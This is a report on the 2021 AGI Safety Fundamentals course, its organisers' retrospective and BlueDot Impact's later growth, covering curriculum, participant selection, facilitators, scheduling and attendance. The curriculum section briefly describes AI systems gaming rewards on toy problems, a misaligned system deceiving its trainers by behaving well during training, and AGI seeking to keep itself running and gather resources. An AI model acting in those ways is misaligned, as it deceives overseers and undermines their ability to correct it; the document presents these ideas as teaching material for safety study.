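# The Summer 2021 AGI Safety Fundamentals course and its retrospective

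## Why the course was created and what the report covers

AGI Safety Fundamentals is an online course that introduces people to research on keeping advanced artificial intelligence safe. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above human level. Much of the course is about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Each week, participants read assigned papers and blog posts, then discuss them in a group of about five, led by a facilitator who already knows the readings.

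EA Cambridge, a student group, started the course in 2021. The group is part of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. It ran the course for the second time that summer, with 168 participants and 28 facilitators. Dewi Erwan, who organised the summer course, then posted a long retrospective on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site.

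### A reading group that suited nobody

In 2020, the only regular activity in Cambridge for people interested in AI safety was a casual reading group, run by Jamie Bernardi, that met to discuss a paper or blog post. Nobody had settled whether members needed to know any machine learning, the methods by which computers learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Newcomers could not follow the conversation and did not come back. Experienced members also got little out of it, because they kept explaining the same basic ideas. Bernardi later concluded that "a space for everyone is a space for no-one". Erwan noticed that even the regulars had large and random gaps in their knowledge.

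Beginners elsewhere were hardly better off. As Bernardi remembers it, the usual advice in 2020 was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a site where researchers post their work, or to talk to a researcher. The posts were unsorted, and a beginner could not tell the important ones from the half-baked ones. Conversations took up researchers' time and favoured people confident enough to ask an expert basic questions. Erwan compares the situation to a physicist urging people to learn quantum physics when no university teaches it.

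In November 2020 Erwan discussed this with Richard Ngo, who was studying foundational questions in alignment while doing a PhD at Cambridge. Ngo offered to compile a structured reading list. The two first tried it on leaders of local AI safety groups around the world, both to test the material and to train people who could lead later discussions. These leaders were sensible candidates for facilitators, though trying the list on them was a poor way to learn how beginners would cope. Ten signed up, and Ngo and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher whose work is on the reading list, each led a group of five for seven weeks between January and March 2021.

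Ngo then revised the list heavily, and Erwan opened applications to the public in late May, expecting about 50 and receiving around five times that. Bernardi remembers this step a little differently. He recalls trials with a couple of groups in Cambridge and plans for a bigger course there, which the pandemic pushed online. Erwan, writing within months of the events, says the pilot drew on group leaders from many places from the start, and mentions the lockdowns only as a possible reason for the unexpected demand.

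### What participants did and read

The summer round opened in mid-July with a talk by Ngo on machine learning, for participants with little or no background in it. Participants then met over video for seven weekly 90-minute discussions, each with about two hours of reading beforehand. After that, they could spend roughly ten hours over four weeks on a final project of their choice and meet once more to discuss the results. The organisers also put together a short alternative to the last three weeks of reading for applicants who cared more about AI governance, the study of how laws, institutions and international agreements should handle AI.

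Ngo published an outline of the curriculum that autumn, before the January 2022 round. He had revised the curriculum since the summer, so some readings in the outline may differ from those the 168 participants saw.

The first half of the outline sets out why anyone would worry. It begins with what "general" intelligence might mean and with the computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that methods relying on sheer computing power have tended to beat methods relying on human design. If that pattern holds, people may build very capable systems whose inner workings they barely understand. The next week covers three ideas that the rest of the course depends on:

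- **Outer alignment.** Many AI systems learn by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Writing a reward that captures what the designers want is difficult, and systems trained on toy problems have often earned high scores by behaving in ways nobody intended.
- **Inner alignment.** Even with the right reward, a system might acquire some other goal during training, one that happened to produce good scores there and leads elsewhere once conditions change.
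- **Instrumental convergence.** The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that almost any goal gives an AGI a reason to keep itself running and to gather resources, since both help with nearly everything.

Another week's readings use these ideas to describe how a catastrophe could happen. In one scenario, a system with the wrong goals deceives its trainers by behaving well during training. Another reading argues that AI progress will at some point speed up dramatically, leaving people too little time to correct mistakes.

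The second half of the course covers proposed remedies, starting with ways of training AI on human data. A system can copy what people do, or it can try to infer what a person wants from how that person acts. It can also learn from people's judgements of its behaviour, which are used to train a second model that predicts those judgements and gives rewards based on them. People can't reliably judge work on a task that is too big or complicated for anyone to check, so the following week looks at breaking tasks into pieces. To summarise a book, for example, a model can summarise short passages, then summarise the summaries, and a person can check each small step. In a related proposal called debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, on the theory that flaws in an argument are easier to see once an opponent has pointed them out.

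The last two weeks cover interpretability (working out in detail what happens inside a trained network), the mathematical research programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an early AI safety organisation), and governance.

The choice of readings also affects what beginners treat as settled. A pilot participant pointed out to Ngo that the revised week on goals presupposed that an AGI would have large-scale goals. Before the pilot, the participant had assumed that any AI trained on an objective must pursue it across the whole world, and had learned otherwise only from one of the readings. Ngo agreed and swapped in part of a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that argues the point. Erwan wondered more broadly whether a separate programme should weigh the arguments for and against the importance of AI safety, since this one mostly introduced the arguments in favour.

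### Why Ngo collected readings instead of writing them

An earlier course project, *Road To AI Safety Excellence* (RAISE), had failed. Toon Alfrink ran it because he thought that a field of about 100 researchers was short of talent and that an online course would help. He and his colleagues spent about two years writing their own material. More than 80 volunteers signed up, but most did not show up consistently, so RAISE began paying people. It never had more than two months of funding in hand, and Alfrink spent nearly all of his time on overheads. Production sped up after the team moved into the EA Hotel, shared housing for people working on such projects. But RAISE closed in June 2019, after an AI safety research organisation stopped funding it and the Long-Term Future Fund turned down a grant request.

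In November 2021, Alfrink added a note to his post-mortem about why the Cambridge course looked likely to succeed. He found that Ngo and Erwan were "simply using existing materials instead of creating their own", which he thought made the work orders of magnitude easier. He had expected the reason to be more money, more time or more senior staff, and was baffled that neither he nor anyone around him had thought of using existing materials.

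Ngo replied that he was confused too, because he had talked to Alfrink about RAISE at the time and the idea hadn't occurred to him. The immediate reasons were mundane. He had modelled the format on other effective altruism programmes at universities, and he didn't have time to write much. He thought the deeper difference was that he had started with a specific group of people who had a problem, with his past self in mind, and made the smallest thing that would solve it.

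This argument has merit, but using existing texts was less of an option in 2019 than it implies. About a dozen of the core readings in Ngo's outline date from 2020 or 2021, after RAISE had shut. Choosing well among existing texts also takes someone who knows the field, and critics thought RAISE lacked such a person. In reply to Leong's (2019) EA Forum question, *Why were people skeptical about RAISE?*, a commenter called Habryka said the team seemed to have no experience of alignment research and no technical background in what it was trying to teach. (Leong attributes RAISE's closure to an attempted study that showed no significant improvement, which differs from Alfrink's explanation.) Ngo was a researcher in the field, which may have mattered as much as the decision to use existing texts.

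Borrowing did make the course easy to copy. Sam Marks adapted it for student groups at Harvard and MIT. The groups' *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* reports that more than 230 people applied and about 130 enrolled in 13 weekly reading groups. About 60 were still attending when the update appeared.

### Two objections to having a course at all

Some people already in the field thought the course unnecessary. They had taught themselves from the original papers and suspected that anyone serious could do the same. Bernardi, who later helped run the course, concedes that someone willing to work through the sources alone was plausibly the sort of person who would make a good researcher, and that there was little sense in teaching large numbers of people when they had few places to go next. His main reply is that assembling a curriculum for oneself takes a long time even for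 clever people, and the cleverest have other things to do. He adds that self-starters can miss the most important ideas, that a growing field eventually needs many people, and that laying out the existing work lets outsiders see the gaps and criticise it.

Feedback from the summer participants supports his claim that the course saves time. One wrote afterwards that they would probably have read most of the material eventually, but that the course had brought especially valuable readings forward "by months or years". However, Erwan chose this quotation by hand, and nobody compared people who took the course with similar people who taught themselves, so the amount of time saved is unknown.

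Peter McCluskey had raised a harder version of the objection in the 2019 discussion of RAISE. He expected the most valuable work in AI safety to come from people who ask questions nobody has thought to ask, and doubted that anyone could teach that. Seven weeks of reading and discussion don't resolve this objection. An introductory course can at most show such people sooner which questions others have already asked.

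The other early worry was that the course, by teaching people to take AGI seriously, might inspire some of them to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. Bernardi considers this a reasonable fear for the time, when few people thought AGI was within reach. But he says that most applicants expressed a genuine interest in working on safety, and that after the release of ChatGPT everyone had heard of AGI, so one course could add little to the attention it was getting.

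Neither answer does much to justify the decision made in 2021. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, more than a year after the summer round, so nobody could have relied on it when making that decision. Applicants to a safety course have an obvious reason to express an interest in safety, and Erwan makes the same point about application forms when explaining how the survey asked about careers. Erwan also mentions participants who went on to work at machine-learning laboratories, but doesn't specify whether they work on safety or on making the systems more capable. Bernardi admits that he did not satisfy everyone. He and his colleagues judged that opening up the field was worth the risk. The argument for doing so is much stronger for later rounds than for the first two.

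### The retrospective and what became of the course

Erwan wrote the retrospective in late 2021, while applications for the January 2022 round were still open, using survey responses received up to mid-November. It is Erwan's own account, written in the first person. Erwan thanks six people for feedback on drafts and takes responsibility for all mistakes.

Erwan gives several reasons for publishing the retrospective. EA Cambridge is part of the effective altruism community and owed it some openness about what it did and how it judged the results. The detailed parts on logistics and mistakes are for people who might want to run something similar, and Erwan advises readers in a hurry to read only the summary, the background and the assessment of impact. Erwan also wanted criticism and hoped to draw more people into building the field. Finally, Erwan wanted to recruit for the course, and the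 text opens with invitations to apply as a participant or a paid facilitator.

So the person who ran the course also evaluated it, and had places to fill. At least one of the people who commented on drafts, Neel Nanda, was also involved in the programme, and Erwan thanks him separately for his extra work on it. The report is more credible because it includes low ratings for parts of the course and a list of mistakes, which an advertisement would have left out. The first mistake listed is the failure to set up a proper team.

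In 2022, the people mainly responsible for the earlier rounds founded a non-profit, BlueDot Impact, to work solely on this course and its sister courses, which then included one on alternative proteins. They brought in teaching experts to make the discussions more engaging, and later renamed the course AI Safety Fundamentals. Erwan is now BlueDot's chief executive, and Bernardi was a co-founder.

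BlueDot Impact's *About us* dates the organisation's "first AI safety course" to 2022, with 400 participants. That course was the first under the new name, since the pilot and the summer round both ran in 2021. BlueDot trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and its total passed 10,000 in 2026. It now offers free courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity, and has awarded $12.6 million in grants to people changing careers or starting projects. It has raised $71 million, moved its headquarters to San Francisco, and plans to grow from 20 staff to 50 within a year.

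## Choosing participants, finding facilitators and forming groups

The retrospective gives two figures for the number of applicants to the summer 2021 round, 268 and 258, and doesn't explain the difference. EA Cambridge accepted 168 applicants, a little under two thirds by either figure. It chose people who fitted the intended audience, and the number of facilitators limited how many it could accept.

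The application form made it difficult to choose participants. It relied on open questions such as "what would you like to learn about AI safety", which some applicants answered at length and others in one sentence. A one-sentence answer might come from a beginner or a busy expert, and reviewers spent a long time trying to work out people's backgrounds. Erwan admits that the decisions were inconsistent and that the organisers probably rejected good candidates who gave short answers. The form for the January 2022 round had drop-down menus and explicit questions about prior experience, so reviewers could at least compare applicants on the same facts.

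Menu answers show little about how someone thinks or why they want to take the course, and by March 2024 BlueDot was again basing most decisions on open questions. In *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, BlueDot's Adam Jones (2024) reports that applicants tried to guess what reviewers wanted and some couldn't fit their answers into the suggested four sentences. BlueDot reworded the questions, explained what it was looking for and raised the guideline to seven sentences.

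Participants who answered the survey after the summer round had a median age of 24 and ranged from 16 to 41. Men made up 82% and women 18%. By ethnicity, 70% were white, 11% East Asian, 8% mixed, 4% South Asian, 1% Black and 7% other. Erwan notes that the share of men matches that among US computer science graduates, but exceeds the 76% among students Cambridge admits to computer science and the 71% in a 2019 survey of effective altruists. Only about half the participants returned the survey, and they could skip questions, so these figures may not describe all 168. They also don't show whether few women applied or reviewers turned more of them down. Erwan added optional demographic questions to the next application form, which could help settle that.

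### Whether reviewers can recognise promise

Erwan left open whether the course should take as many people as possible, perhaps more than 1,000 a year, or focus on those most likely to contribute to research. A larger course might have its own benefits if it's useful for many people to understand the arguments about AI risk. Focusing on the most promising people only makes sense if reviewers can identify them, and Erwan wasn't sure they could.

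BlueDot's March 2024 round offers a partial test. Its reviewers rated each application on a scale from "strong no" to "strong yes". They usually accepted applicants with either of the two "yes" ratings, and some rated "neutral". In *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) checked whether participants with the top rating had done better on the course than the rest.

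| Outcome | Rated "strong yes" | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator picked them out as especially promising | 11% | 5% |
| Submitted a high-quality final project | 14% | 12% |
| Missed at most one session | 28% | 30% |

Only the first difference is statistically significant (p = 0.04), meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about one time in 25 if the ratings were unrelated to facilitators' recommendations. But there were three comparisons, and if they were independent, the chance of at least one passing the usual 0.05 threshold by luck would be about 14%. Reviewers and facilitators may also like the same things, such as enthusiasm and fluency, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence of who will do good work later.

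Jones suspects that two effects cancel out in the other two rows. The top-rated applicants tended to be keener but also busier, and some with senior jobs saw no need for a project because their work already amounted to one.

As further evidence that the ratings have some predictive power, Jones notes that applicants rated "neutral" made up 25% of participants but only 20% of "strong participants". This evidence is much weaker than it looks, because Jones automatically counted everyone rated "strong yes" as a strong participant. Neutral applicants would have been under-represented in that group even if reviewers had assigned ratings at random.

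These comparisons all leave out the people BlueDot turned away. Reviewers might be good at separating hopeless applications from decent ones even if they are bad at ranking the decent ones, but data on admitted people alone can't show this. To find out, BlueDot would have to admit some low-rated applicants, perhaps by lottery, and see how they did. Jones looked up a few rejected applicants, found some who were seriously trying to get into AI safety or had already succeeded, and concluded that BlueDot probably should have accepted them. These cases suggest that reviewers overlooked able people, though anyone who entered the field without the course may not have needed it.

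Career stage made a larger difference than the ratings. Among PhD students, 27% submitted a high-quality project, compared with 6% of postdocs and professors, the lowest rate of any group. Professionals attended most reliably, averaging 7.6 sessions and missing 1.8 they were due to attend. Undergraduates attended 5.9 and missed 3.2. The few high-school pupils, whom BlueDot had tried to select for commitment, attended only 4.5 and missed 3.4. Jones doesn't give the size of each group, and some may have been small. Still, the attendance pattern matched BlueDot's experience on other courses, and Jones planned to favour PhD students and professionals over undergraduates in the next round.

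Of the strong participants whose country BlueDot knew, 94% came from countries with an average GDP per head above $20,000, compared with 81% of other participants. Jones refused to select by country because it seemed unfair and because the cause of the difference might be something BlueDot could address directly, such as poor internet connections.

BlueDot Impact's review of the June 2024 round considers a stricter policy of admitting only people who can already think critically, write clearly and tell good research ideas from bad ones. Few applicants would qualify, and the course would have to change considerably to suit them.

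BlueDot's present criteria are easier to state than those of 2021. According to BlueDot Impact, a reviewer of about 1,000 applications to its Technical AI Safety course found that most rejected applicants had misunderstood the course's purpose, lacked the technical background or given too little evidence of commitment. Applicants don't need a computer science degree, and it counts in their favour if they have trained a small neural network at home or set aside time or money for a career change.

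The drawback of asking for commitment in an introductory course is that it favours people already heading into the field. BlueDot Impact found that 105 participants in its 2022 round had since moved into AI safety work. Of these, 20 had expressed no interest in such a career when they applied, and BlueDot believes most of the 20 would not be in the field without the course. A strict test of commitment might have excluded the people whose plans the course changed most. BlueDot can now send newcomers to gentler courses first, an option EA Cambridge didn't have in 2021.

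For years, however, the organisers had little choice between a broad and a selective course. Jones notes that the number of facilitators had usually limited the number of places, including in March 2024.

### The shortage of facilitators

The summer round had 28 facilitators. Five of them led two groups each, which made 33 groups of about five participants. Three facilitators focused on governance and the rest on technical research. Erwan classed 11 facilitators as being at the level of a computer science undergraduate, 13 as having machine-learning skills but no PhD, three as having a PhD in machine learning and one as a machine-learning professional. The retrospective describes these categories as rough.

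Some facilitators had led many discussions before, and others had led none. On average, the 15 who answered the facilitators' survey had already read 68% of the core readings and 38% of the optional ones, so they were reading about a third of the core material for the first time, along with their groups.

EA Cambridge offered facilitators a one-hour workshop, where they discussed good practice and took turns playing the facilitator in a difficult discussion. They also had a written guide with tips and questions for each week. According to AI Safety Fundamentals' *Why facilitate?*, BlueDot later extended the training to two weeks, each with two hours of independent study and a two-hour group discussion. The extra training covers how to lead a discussion, and facilitators are responsible for their own knowledge of AI safety. AI Safety, Ethics and Society, a separate online course, still gave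 its facilitators only one hour of training in late 2025.

Erwan expected a shortage of qualified facilitators to limit the January 2022 round too, and offered each facilitator an £800 stipend, to keep or donate, so that nobody had to decline for financial reasons. Summer facilitators had spent 2.6 hours a week on the course in addition to the 90-minute discussions, for a total of about 29 hours over seven weeks. At that workload, the stipend comes to roughly £28 an hour.

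Even so, the shortage of facilitators continued. The 2022 round had 450 applications and 342 offers, enough people for almost 70 groups of five. BlueDot Impact recalls messaging acquaintances at the last minute to ask whether they could facilitate or knew anyone who could, and calls the shortage a significant barrier to growth.

BlueDot mainly responded by having fewer people lead more groups. In 2024 it began hiring "teaching fellows" on short contracts, each responsible for five to ten groups. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment Teaching Fellow*, an advert for the June 2024 round, offered £4,900 to £9,600 for 16 weeks at 15 to 30 hours a week, depending on the number of sessions. That is about £20 an hour, less than the £27 to £40 that AI Safety Fundamentals estimated for ordinary facilitators. However, fellows could count on far more work.

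BlueDot noticed that people who led several groups ran better discussions and gave more useful comments on the curriculum. Practice may explain this, but good facilitators may also be more willing to take on extra groups, or BlueDot may be more willing to give them more. BlueDot relied less on the assumption that practice improves facilitators because it watched candidates lead a mock discussion before hiring them. Jones named the scheme as one of several changes that had created more places, and thought these changes might make the choice between a broad and a selective course a practical one.

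In its newest listing, *Facilitator*, online in April 2026, BlueDot Impact wants much more expertise: facilitators should know the subject well beyond the curriculum and have worked on it directly. It pays $250 a session for a first group, which works out at $50 an hour for three hours of preparation and two of discussion, and $150 a session for each additional group. Some of the 2021 facilitators, especially the undergraduates, would struggle to meet these requirements.

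The listing also describes groups of six to ten, larger than the groups of five in 2021. Bigger groups need fewer facilitators but leave each participant less time to speak. If everyone speaks equally, each person has 18 minutes in a 90-minute discussion among five, and 12 minutes in a two-hour discussion among ten. Facilitators can recover some of this time by splitting participants into smaller online rooms for part of the session.

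### Sorting participants into groups

The reading group in Cambridge had failed partly because it mixed beginners with people who knew the field. Erwan therefore wanted groups whose members had similar backgrounds, and they also had to be free at the same time every week, in time zones from California to India. The organisers formed the groups in four steps:

1. They ranked participants and facilitators by their estimated knowledge of AI safety, expertise in machine learning and career level.
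2. They divided the ranking into blocks of 15 participants and added three facilitators of similar rank to each block.
3. They sent each block its own poll on LettuceMeet, a website where people mark the hours when they are free.
4. Thomas Woodside's algorithm collected the answers and searched for three weekly times, each suiting one facilitator and a different five participants.

The last step is hard to do by hand because there are 756,756 ways to divide 15 people among three facilitators in groups of five. A larger block would give the algorithm more combinations to try, but it would also put people with less in common together. Erwan considered sending one poll to everybody, which would have been very messy. Another option was to form the groups first and let them find their own times, but with so many time zones, some groups would probably have had no time in common.

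A single ranking matches people only crudely on three different things. A machine-learning engineer who has never read about AI safety could rank next to someone who has read a lot about it but can't program, even though they need different help. The ranking was still a big improvement on taking everyone who turned up, and facilitators said afterwards that matching people by expertise was important.

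LettuceMeet caused most of the trouble. For participants in India, four and a half hours ahead of British summer time, the site showed only one hour of the day. Erwan polled them on When2meet instead and copied their answers into LettuceMeet by hand. The polls also showed the dates of the first week, so some people marked when they were free that week rather than every week. Erwan had tried to explain this and accepts the blame for the confusion.

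In California the site showed all the hours, but under misleading dates. Erwan had created the polls in British time, with each column running from midnight to midnight. When Monday begins in Britain, it is 4pm on Sunday in California, so the column labelled "Sunday" there ran from 4pm on Sunday to 4pm on Monday, and nothing marked the change of day. Someone in California who was free at 9am on Monday had to mark 9am in the Sunday column. If they used the Monday column instead, they were offering 9am on Tuesday, and even a perfect algorithm could have given them a time they couldn't make.

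Erwan worked with Adam Krivka on a replacement in Airtable, an online database, for the following round. It needed to display times correctly everywhere and handle changes to people's schedules during the course. Once the summer round had begun, the main administrative tasks included finding other groups for people who had missed their own, supporting facilitators and organising speaker events.

Meeting locally would avoid the time-zone problem. Erwan thinks that local discussions probably convey the ideas more accurately and build a lasting community, and the organisers planned to form local groups in the next round where they could. Harvard and MIT later did this with 13 groups. But most cities don't have enough applicants or capable facilitators, and a city that can fill only one group has to mix people of every level. This would bring back the problem that made the Cambridge reading group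 fail. For most places a global course seems better, and it becomes easier to organise as it grows. Jones found that the larger intake in March 2024 made it easier to even out group sizes and to find another suitable group for someone whose plans changed.

### How much of the work software could take over

Erwan ran the summer round without a proper team. BlueDot Impact reports that, for the 2022 round, applications took two people two weeks, and logistics then took one person three months of full-time work. This work left little time to improve the discussions or help the most engaged participants.

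By March 2024 BlueDot had its own tools to collect people's availability and match groups by time and experience. Participants also confirmed their place by filling in the availability form. Some still gave unusable answers, such as a single free hour for a two-hour session, so BlueDot changed the form to require longer blocks. It has since published the code for both tools. Participants could also use the course website to move to another group for a week, and they made 1,052 requests to switch. Staff had to handle 15% of these (about 160) by hand, often because no suitable group existed. Jones attributes many of the other manual cases to faults in the website.

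BlueDot also began scoring applications with AI. In a pilot, AI systems scored applicants as accurately as people did, provided that staff defined the criteria clearly and adjusted the instructions. A person still made every decision, and reading more than 1,000 applications took several days. Applicants could ask for a person to rescore their application. Jones worried that the systems might be biased against unusual candidates, so he had likely outliers flagged for a closer look, but BlueDot hadn't rigorously tested whether this worked.

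Matching the accuracy of human ratings achieves little if those ratings hardly predicted who would attend or do a good project. Language models would more clearly help with consistency, which was the weakness in 2021. *LLMs for High-Volume Application Review* (2026) describes how scores drift apart when reviewers differ in expertise and attention. It also cites studies in which language models given good instructions, a scoring guide and examples agreed with human raters nearly as well as the raters agreed with one another. These models can apply the same standard to everyone, but someone still has to check whether that standard selects the right people.

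BlueDot Impact later estimated that the logistics of one course took about a fifth of a full-time job, but that figure excludes much of the work. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Course Operations Specialist* advertised a full-time post from January to May 2025 to handle communications, coordinate facilitators and answer participants' questions. Jack & Jill's *Course Operations Lead at BlueDot Impact*, a recruiter's listing from 2026, describes a role managing more than 40 facilitators, replacing manual routines on Slack and judging hundreds of applications a week. The role requires the ability to review more than 100 applications a day, which leaves less than five minutes for each in an eight-hour day.

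## Running the discussions and final projects

Participants in the summer round spent an average of 4.8 hours a week on the course, including the discussion. In the post-programme survey, 83 of them rated each part out of 10.

| Part of the course | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | 8.41 | 1.59 |
| Discussions | 7.80 | 2.06 |
| Speaker events | 7.76 | 1.32 |
| Readings | 7.48 | 1.71 |
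| Final project | 6.55 | 2.52 |
| Exercises | 5.74 | 1.98 |

The standard deviation measures how much the ratings varied. The means are probably too high, because about half the participants never returned the survey, and those who had stopped participating had the least reason to. The ranking of the parts is more reliable, since roughly the same people rated all of them.

### Exercises and readings

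The exercises were longer questions to think about during or after the readings. Facilitators didn't bring them up in the discussions, so most participants skipped them or got little out of them. A few found them very helpful.

BlueDot later made exercises part of the meeting. In an activity called "teach-swap-explain", each person researches a topic beforehand, explains it to a partner and then discusses it with the whole group. Jones (2024) reports in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that participants consistently named the activity as a favourite, partly because it gave them a reason to do the exercise.

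One participant in the June 2024 round told BlueDot Impact that the activity works badly if people haven't prepared or have all picked the same topic. BlueDot Impact advises new facilitators to divide up the topics at the end of the previous meeting and to ask anyone who arrives unprepared to reschedule. The facilitator who wrote this advice used to let unprepared people listen in silence, but found that they still disrupted the session and often came unprepared again.

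The 2021 participants liked having the readings in a sensible order, but a few found them "philosophical" or abstract and wanted more about current machine learning. By 2024 the course had participants try to break real AI models, and several participants BlueDot interviewed said hands-on work like this helped them remember the ideas. Beginners would have found such exercises much harder in 2021, before ChatGPT.

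The difficulty of the readings remained a problem. Jones found that very low ratings for readings in March 2024 came about equally from people who found them too easy and people who found them too hard. He took this as a sign that the level was right and that BlueDot didn't need to split the course by technical skill. But a course that mixes two audiences with different needs would produce the same pattern. In the following round, the interpretability readings got the highest ratings of any week but also the most complaints, mostly from people who found them very hard.

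Even after seven weeks, the 2021 participants often said they were confused about inner and outer alignment and about debate between AI systems. They also struggled with two other ideas:

- **Mesa-optimisers** are trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve a goal, which may differ from the one their designers had in mind.
- **Iterated amplification** is a proposal in which a person tackles a hard task with the help of several AI assistants, a new AI learns to imitate the result, and the cycle repeats with better assistants.

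Inner and outer alignment still confused people in June 2024. About eight weeks after studying how a model learns from people's judgements, most interviewees could roughly explain it, but few could describe how the feedback changes the model. BlueDot had also invited people who dropped out, but none replied, so the average participant probably understood less than the interviewees.

### What good facilitators did

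About 83% of survey respondents felt comfortable contributing to the discussions. Another 11% said they could "kind of" contribute, and 2% felt they couldn't. Their reasons included knowing less than the others, being more junior, having no strong opinion on the topic and struggling with the language.

Some facilitators found ways to get everyone to participate. Some groups spent about the first ten minutes reading the suggested questions and writing new ones, then voted on which to discuss. Others used a shared document for questions and comments, or had each participant choose a week, summarise its readings and chair the discussion. Facilitators also advised future facilitators to leave time for socialising at the start, ask what people wanted from the session and bring the discussion back to the topic when it drifted.

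The participants BlueDot Impact interviewed in 2024 valued similar habits. They liked having time to think before speaking, and facilitators who summarised people's points clearly and put questions to anyone who had been quiet for a while. Splitting into pairs kept more people involved but was less useful for very technical topics, where neither partner might know the answer.

Jones found that asking how to improve a proposal led to better discussions than asking why it might fail or whether it was any good. The statements participants voted on in some activities needed to be more controversial, because people agreed too much.

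In 2021, some participants wanted to talk for hours, while others were tired or had run out of things to say after an hour. Erwan decided to keep 90 minutes as the default, let groups finish after 60 minutes and encourage a break halfway through. BlueDot's current sessions last two hours.

### Measuring attendance

About 120 of the 168 participants (71%) attended at least 75% of the discussions, meaning at least six of the seven. This estimate probably relies on forms that facilitators were supposed to fill in after each meeting. Erwan planned automatic emails for those who forgot. According to BlueDot Impact, nobody was tracking attendance even at the start of 2023, and self-reporting was patchy.

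Later rounds used a different measure, so the percentages below don't show a trend from 2021 onwards.

| Round | Measure | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2021 | Attended at least 75% of discussions | 71% |
| February 2023 | Attended the last discussion before projects | 44% (estimate) |
| March 2024 | Attended the last discussion before projects | 74% |
| June 2024 | Attended the last discussion before projects | 67% |

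Someone who attended the first six discussions and missed the seventh would count towards the 2021 figure but not the later measure. Someone who attended only the last discussion would count only towards the later measure.

The June 2024 round also had an extra week, so its last discussion was session 8. BlueDot Impact suspects that the extra week lowered attendance. BlueDot's review gives the March figure as 71%, while Jones gives it as 74%, and the review doesn't explain the difference.

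Bernardi's completion rates are even harder to interpret. He puts the course's rate at "closer to 80%" and BlueDot's average at about 75%, compared with around 20% for large open online courses, but he doesn't define completion. This course also required an application and turned many people away, while open courses accept anyone who signs up, so much of the gap could come from selecting more motivated people.

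### Groups that fell apart

Some of the 2021 groups thrived, but a few seemed to "whittle away to nothing". Erwan points to weak facilitation, badly matched members and the trouble of rescheduling across time zones. The organisers emailed everyone a drop-out form after the first week, but they were also slow to react and did too little when people missed several meetings. These are Erwan's impressions, and the retrospective doesn't give the number of groups that collapsed.

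Absences can easily disrupt a group of five, even with a good facilitator. If each person independently attends three meetings out of four, two or fewer will turn up to about one meeting in ten. In a group of eight, this would happen less than once in 200 meetings. Real absences are unlikely to be independent, since people have less reason to return after a nearly empty meeting. Still, BlueDot's move to groups of about eight probably made absences less disruptive.

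Erwan's remedies included backup facilitators, early one-to-one conversations between facilitators and participants, and moving people out of failing groups. Erwan also wanted participants to be able to join another group for a week. In summer 2021, participants who couldn't attend their usual session had to message Erwan, persuade their whole group to reschedule, or miss the discussion.

At the start of 2023, BlueDot Impact still needed 5 to 10 minutes to move one person to another group by hand. At that rate, the 1,052 requests in March 2024 would have taken 88 to 175 hours, but by then software handled most of them. BlueDot Impact tells applicants that they can switch as often as they like and choose from 10 to 30 groups, depending on the size of the course. Each course week runs from Sunday to Saturday, so it includes a day from each of two weekends, and someone who is away for one can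 attend on the other.

All this switching makes groups less stable for the people who stay in them. One participant in March 2024 complained that their group had only two or three regulars. Some participants who switched groups in the June round felt welcome, while others felt less connected and hesitated to speak. Jones thinks BlueDot has the right balance between flexibility and stability.

BlueDot Impact also began disbanding groups that had become too small, which can upset people who liked their group. In June 2024, some participants and facilitators told BlueDot that the disruption was frustrating. One group got little warning and no chance to continue, which BlueDot concedes was probably a mistake.

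In March 2024 BlueDot tried removing people automatically after two absences in a row. A bug removed some participants by mistake, and staff had to deal with confused messages from people who had been emailed that they were off the course. Jones found no clear improvement in attendance. He still thinks the idea could work, because few of the people who were correctly removed complained, but the bug makes the trial poor evidence either way.

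### Talks, socials and the lack of a team

Erwan thinks a proper team would have made many of the other mistakes less serious. The course had only two socials, both about halfway through, and each drew around ten people. Those who came found them very valuable, and many participants said meeting others was a major benefit of the course.

Participants could also join Donut, an app that pairs people at random for one-to-one conversations. Its free plan could match only 24 people, but the programme had about 200, including facilitators. The paid plan cost $479 a month, which Erwan considered ridiculously expensive, though he wondered whether it would have been worth paying for. It probably would have been, since two months would have cost less than one of the £800 stipends for facilitators in the next round.

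The five speaker events drew about 30 people on average. Those who didn't attend mostly cited the time zone or short notice, though they could watch recordings. One participant said the events made it clear how few women worked in AI safety, and suggested inviting more female researchers. Michael Aird gave a talk on "theory of change", which means working out how research would lead to a real benefit. Erwan had put off organising the talk, so it came towards the end of the project period, too late to help most people choose a project.

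The course then "kind of ebbed away", as Erwan puts it. For later rounds, Erwan proposed opening with an event where people could ask questions and meet participants from other groups, and ending with a careers fair.

BlueDot still had trouble with events as a bigger organisation. Jones calls its first opening event in March 2024 poor, because it tried to fit in too much. A second opening event, for people in other time zones, focused on introductions and went much better. The round ended with an event where graduates presented their projects. In the next round, few people signed up for co-working sessions, and some of those interviewed wanted more networking but didn't mention the networking events BlueDot had held.

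BlueDot Impact also dropped the introductory machine-learning week. In 2021 this was a talk by Ngo, but it later became readings and exercises with no discussion, due in the same week as the groups' first meeting. BlueDot said people mixed the two up, so from June 2024 it moved the essential material into the first full week and made some of the rest optional.

In an EA Forum thread started by Clifford, one participant in a later round called the readings "an easy win" for anyone wanting to demystify machine learning. BlueDot now sends beginners to a separate, self-paced two-hour course, according to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*.

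### Final projects

Most of the low ratings for the 2021 projects came from people who hadn't completed one, so the mean of 6.55 is a poor measure of what the projects were like for those who did.

Those participants often valued the deadline most. Some had already planned to do the work, but said the course made sure they finished it and improved the result. Many wanted more than ten hours, more help or a partner. One wanted a 15-minute conversation about the scope of the idea before starting. The organisers were unsure how to structure the projects and didn't publish full details until around week six.

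For the next round, Erwan planned to explain the projects from the beginning, hold regular check-ins, allow teams and arrange some mentoring from AI safety organisations. Participants with ambitious ideas could take longer and perhaps get funding. Erwan also wanted a showcase where people could present their work. He hadn't decided whether to expect a project from everyone.

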